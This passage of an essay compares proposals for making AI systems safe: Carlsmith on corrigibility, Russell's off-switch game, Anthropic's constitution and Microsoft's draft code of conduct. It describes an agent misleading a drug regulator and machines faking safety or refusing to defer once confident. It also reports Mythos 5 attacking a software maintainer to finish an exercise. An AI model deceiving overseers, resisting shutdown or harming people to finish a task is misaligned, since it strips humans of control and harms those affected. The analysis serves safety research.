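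A balance of power between machines wouldn't be enough by itself to protect people. If some machines aimed to make staples and others thumbtacks, they might avoid conflict with one another and still have no use for us. Carlsmith says people, or something that cares about them, would need enough power to protect what matters.

One reader of the essay thinks its argument must be wrong. If it were bad for us to share the world with powerful beings who don't have our values, population growth would be bad for us too, since other people's values also differ from ours. But few of us would be better off if there were only 800 million people. The reader accepts that things could go badly if AI systems formed a coalition against humans. That exception matters a great deal because other people usually make us better off for two reasons that might not apply to a superintelligence. No one person can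 overpower the rest, and we have things to offer each other.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). If we can't predict what a mind will want after training or natural selection has changed it, he says, we can't predict what our own distant descendants will want either. By the book's reasoning, they would find no joy in life and would kill anyone weaker than themselves. He thinks the argument therefore proves too much. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training tells us nothing about later goals, and that people can influence AI systems only at the beginning.

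A reply in the comments, apparently from a co-author of the book, compares values to the design of an engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but a good engineer can still improve one. In the same way, people who love life can deliberately create others who love it. Hanson's objection still partly holds, because much cultural change is not deliberate, but our descendants will at least start from human brains and human upbringings. The main disagreement is whether AI systems start from somewhere comparable, and Carlsmith thinks it isn't clear that the characters developers give their chatbots are very far from the human range.

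### Carlsmith's case for imperfect machines

Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that we can avoid having to give an AI exactly the right values. He uses Yudkowsky's terms "sovereign" and "corrigible". A sovereign AI would run the future without accepting correction, so people would have to trust its values completely. A corrigible AI might have imperfect values, but it would follow instructions and let people correct it or shut it down.

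Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. He points out that even a machine that cared about our future exactly as we would on reflection might take control to protect that future from us. He therefore wants developers to build machines that follow instructions safely, which he thinks leaves much more room for error.

The motives that matter most for this are about actions rather than long-term results. An honest woman asks herself whether what she is about to say is a lie, and she won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five next week. Carlsmith wants a machine to treat instructions in a similar way. If people tell it to shut down, it should do so, even though it will then be unable to follow any more instructions.

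Suppose training produces a machine that cares about something slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". The two match in every case the machine meets during training but differ in some strange cases. The machine may still be safe, as long as honesty and schmonesty also match in the cases where lying would help it gain power. Two people can also disagree about unusual cases and both be honest.

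Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. An image classifier may make mistakes that no human would and still identify cats reliably in photographs unlike those it trained on. But if you searched for the picture it rated most catlike, you might well find something that didn't look like a cat, because the search would favour pictures that the classifier wrongly rates highly. Pursuing a long-term goal as hard as possible is like that search, while rejecting forbidden actions is more like judging whether a given photograph shows a cat.

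He says nobody has given a good argument that corrigibility is fragile in the way that value may be. Such an argument would have to show that a small error in a machine's motives probably leads to a catastrophic grab for power, not just to odd behaviour.

But sorting actions is harder when the machine also has a goal that the rules get in the way of. Suppose an AI agent is trying to win approval for a new drug and has three plans:

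| Plan | Expected profit |
| --- | --- |
| Lie to the regulator | 100 |
| Mislead the regulator without saying anything false | 97 |
| Report all the results openly | 60 |

If its only rule is not to lie, it will choose the second plan. AI researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Developers can ban misleading statements too, but a superintelligence may find a third plan they haven't thought of.

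The rule also needs enough weight. If developers widen it to cover both kinds of deception and set the penalty at 50, the first two plans are worth 50 and 47, so the agent reports openly. But if the drug were ten times as profitable, the plans would be worth 950, 920 and 600, and the agent would lie. If the rule had infinite weight, the agent might refuse to say anything that had the slightest chance of being false. Carlsmith thinks developers will have to find a balance.

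Several readers were less hopeful. One argued that we can learn little about a very intelligent machine from its good behaviour in new situations, because it might behave well only while people could control it. Carlsmith also worries about machines that only pretend to be safe, and says his argument about imperfect motives doesn't solve that problem.

Carlsmith also observed in 2025 that no AI system had yet gone rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 fit that observation, since the models were trying to finish their exercises. But they also show that instruction-following can fail in the situations where it matters. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, an explicit instruction not to attack made harmful actions much rarer but didn't eliminate them. A superintelligence would need to follow such instructions far more reliably.

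Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange, poorly understood motives in machines smarter than we are. He hopes less powerful systems will follow instructions well enough to help researchers find a better method.

### Russell's remedy: uncertainty

Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain about what those preferences are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues, shows how this could make a machine accept being switched off.

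Suppose a household robot estimates that a plan it is considering has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −15. The owner knows which value is correct.

| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
| --- | --- |
| Carries out the plan | $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 2.5$ |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the owner decide | $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$ |

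The robot does best by letting the owner decide, because she will stop it only if the plan is bad. If $u$ is the plan's value to her and she always decides correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u], 0),$$

so the robot never loses by leaving the off switch in her hands.

This robot obeys because its goal is to do what its owner wants, and it treats her orders as evidence about that. A paperclip maximizer could be just as uncertain about human preferences, but its goal doesn't depend on $u$, so the uncertainty would give it no reason to wait for permission. Russell's remedy therefore assumes that developers can give a machine one particular goal, which MIRI says they don't know how to do.

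The remedy could also fail if training only partly succeeded. The machine in the space colony might want to satisfy the colonists but have learned to consider only hypotheses about pleasure. It could then be unsure which pleasures they prefer but certain that variety is worthless, so if they complained of boredom, it would look for a better pleasure.

Even with the right hypotheses, the machine's reason to defer gets weaker as it learns. Once it is certain that a plan is worth 10, letting the owner decide gains nothing, and if she wrongly stops one good plan in ten, asking her reduces the expected value to 9. Not deferring is harmless if the machine does know better, but disastrous if it is confidently wrong. Carlsmith adds that a machine might resolve its uncertainty in ways we would hate, such as scanning people's brains.

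### Anthropic's remedy: good character, with oversight first

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that describes the character it wants the model to have. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, but it also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

Anthropic considers training an AI to care only about conforming to some outside authority, such as a company or a document. Such a system might refuse to help build a biological weapon because the rules forbid it, without caring about the victims. Anthropic sees an advantage in this, because a system with no values of its own would be less likely to resist human control. But if the system ever stopped conforming, it would have no other reason to behave decently. Anthropic also worries about making AI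 minds less humanlike than necessary, since humanlike minds are the only kind we have much experience with.

The constitution asks Claude to have good values, but also to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, above even its broader ethical judgement. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or escape to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect and Claude might have bad values without knowing it.

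Each part is therefore meant to protect against the failure of the other. If training instils good values but not respect for oversight, people might lose control to a machine that still treats them decently. If it instils respect for oversight but not good values, people can find the fault and correct it. If each part had a 10 per cent chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because the same company instils both parts in the same network using much the same methods.

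The fragility argument is strongest when a machine has learned decent values but is outside human control. Such a machine might be far safer than a paperclip maximizer, but if its values lacked something important, nobody could correct them.

As we saw with Mythos 5, a model can also use a correct moral belief as an excuse. Giving a machine better values won't help much if its drive to finish a task distorts its view of what it is doing.

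### Microsoft's remedy: control before the task

Microsoft addressed the pressure to finish a task more directly in September 2026, in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

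This remedy could work for a machine that obeys people without caring about them. If the machine always puts human control first, the colonists can stop it even if it doesn't understand why variety matters to them. That goal is much simpler than the whole of human value. The remedy is close to what Carlsmith recommends, and it shares the problems he describes. Developers still have to say what counts as working around a rule, and a strict ranking could make a machine so averse to any loss of human control that it did nothing useful.

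If training only partly succeeded, the machine might accept the ranking when asked about it but stop following it during a long task, much as reminders stopped working on Mythos 5 after a few more turns of work. A machine that obeyed without caring would then have nothing else to restrain it. It would also have no reason of its own to refuse a terrible order from the people in control if the rules didn't forbid it.
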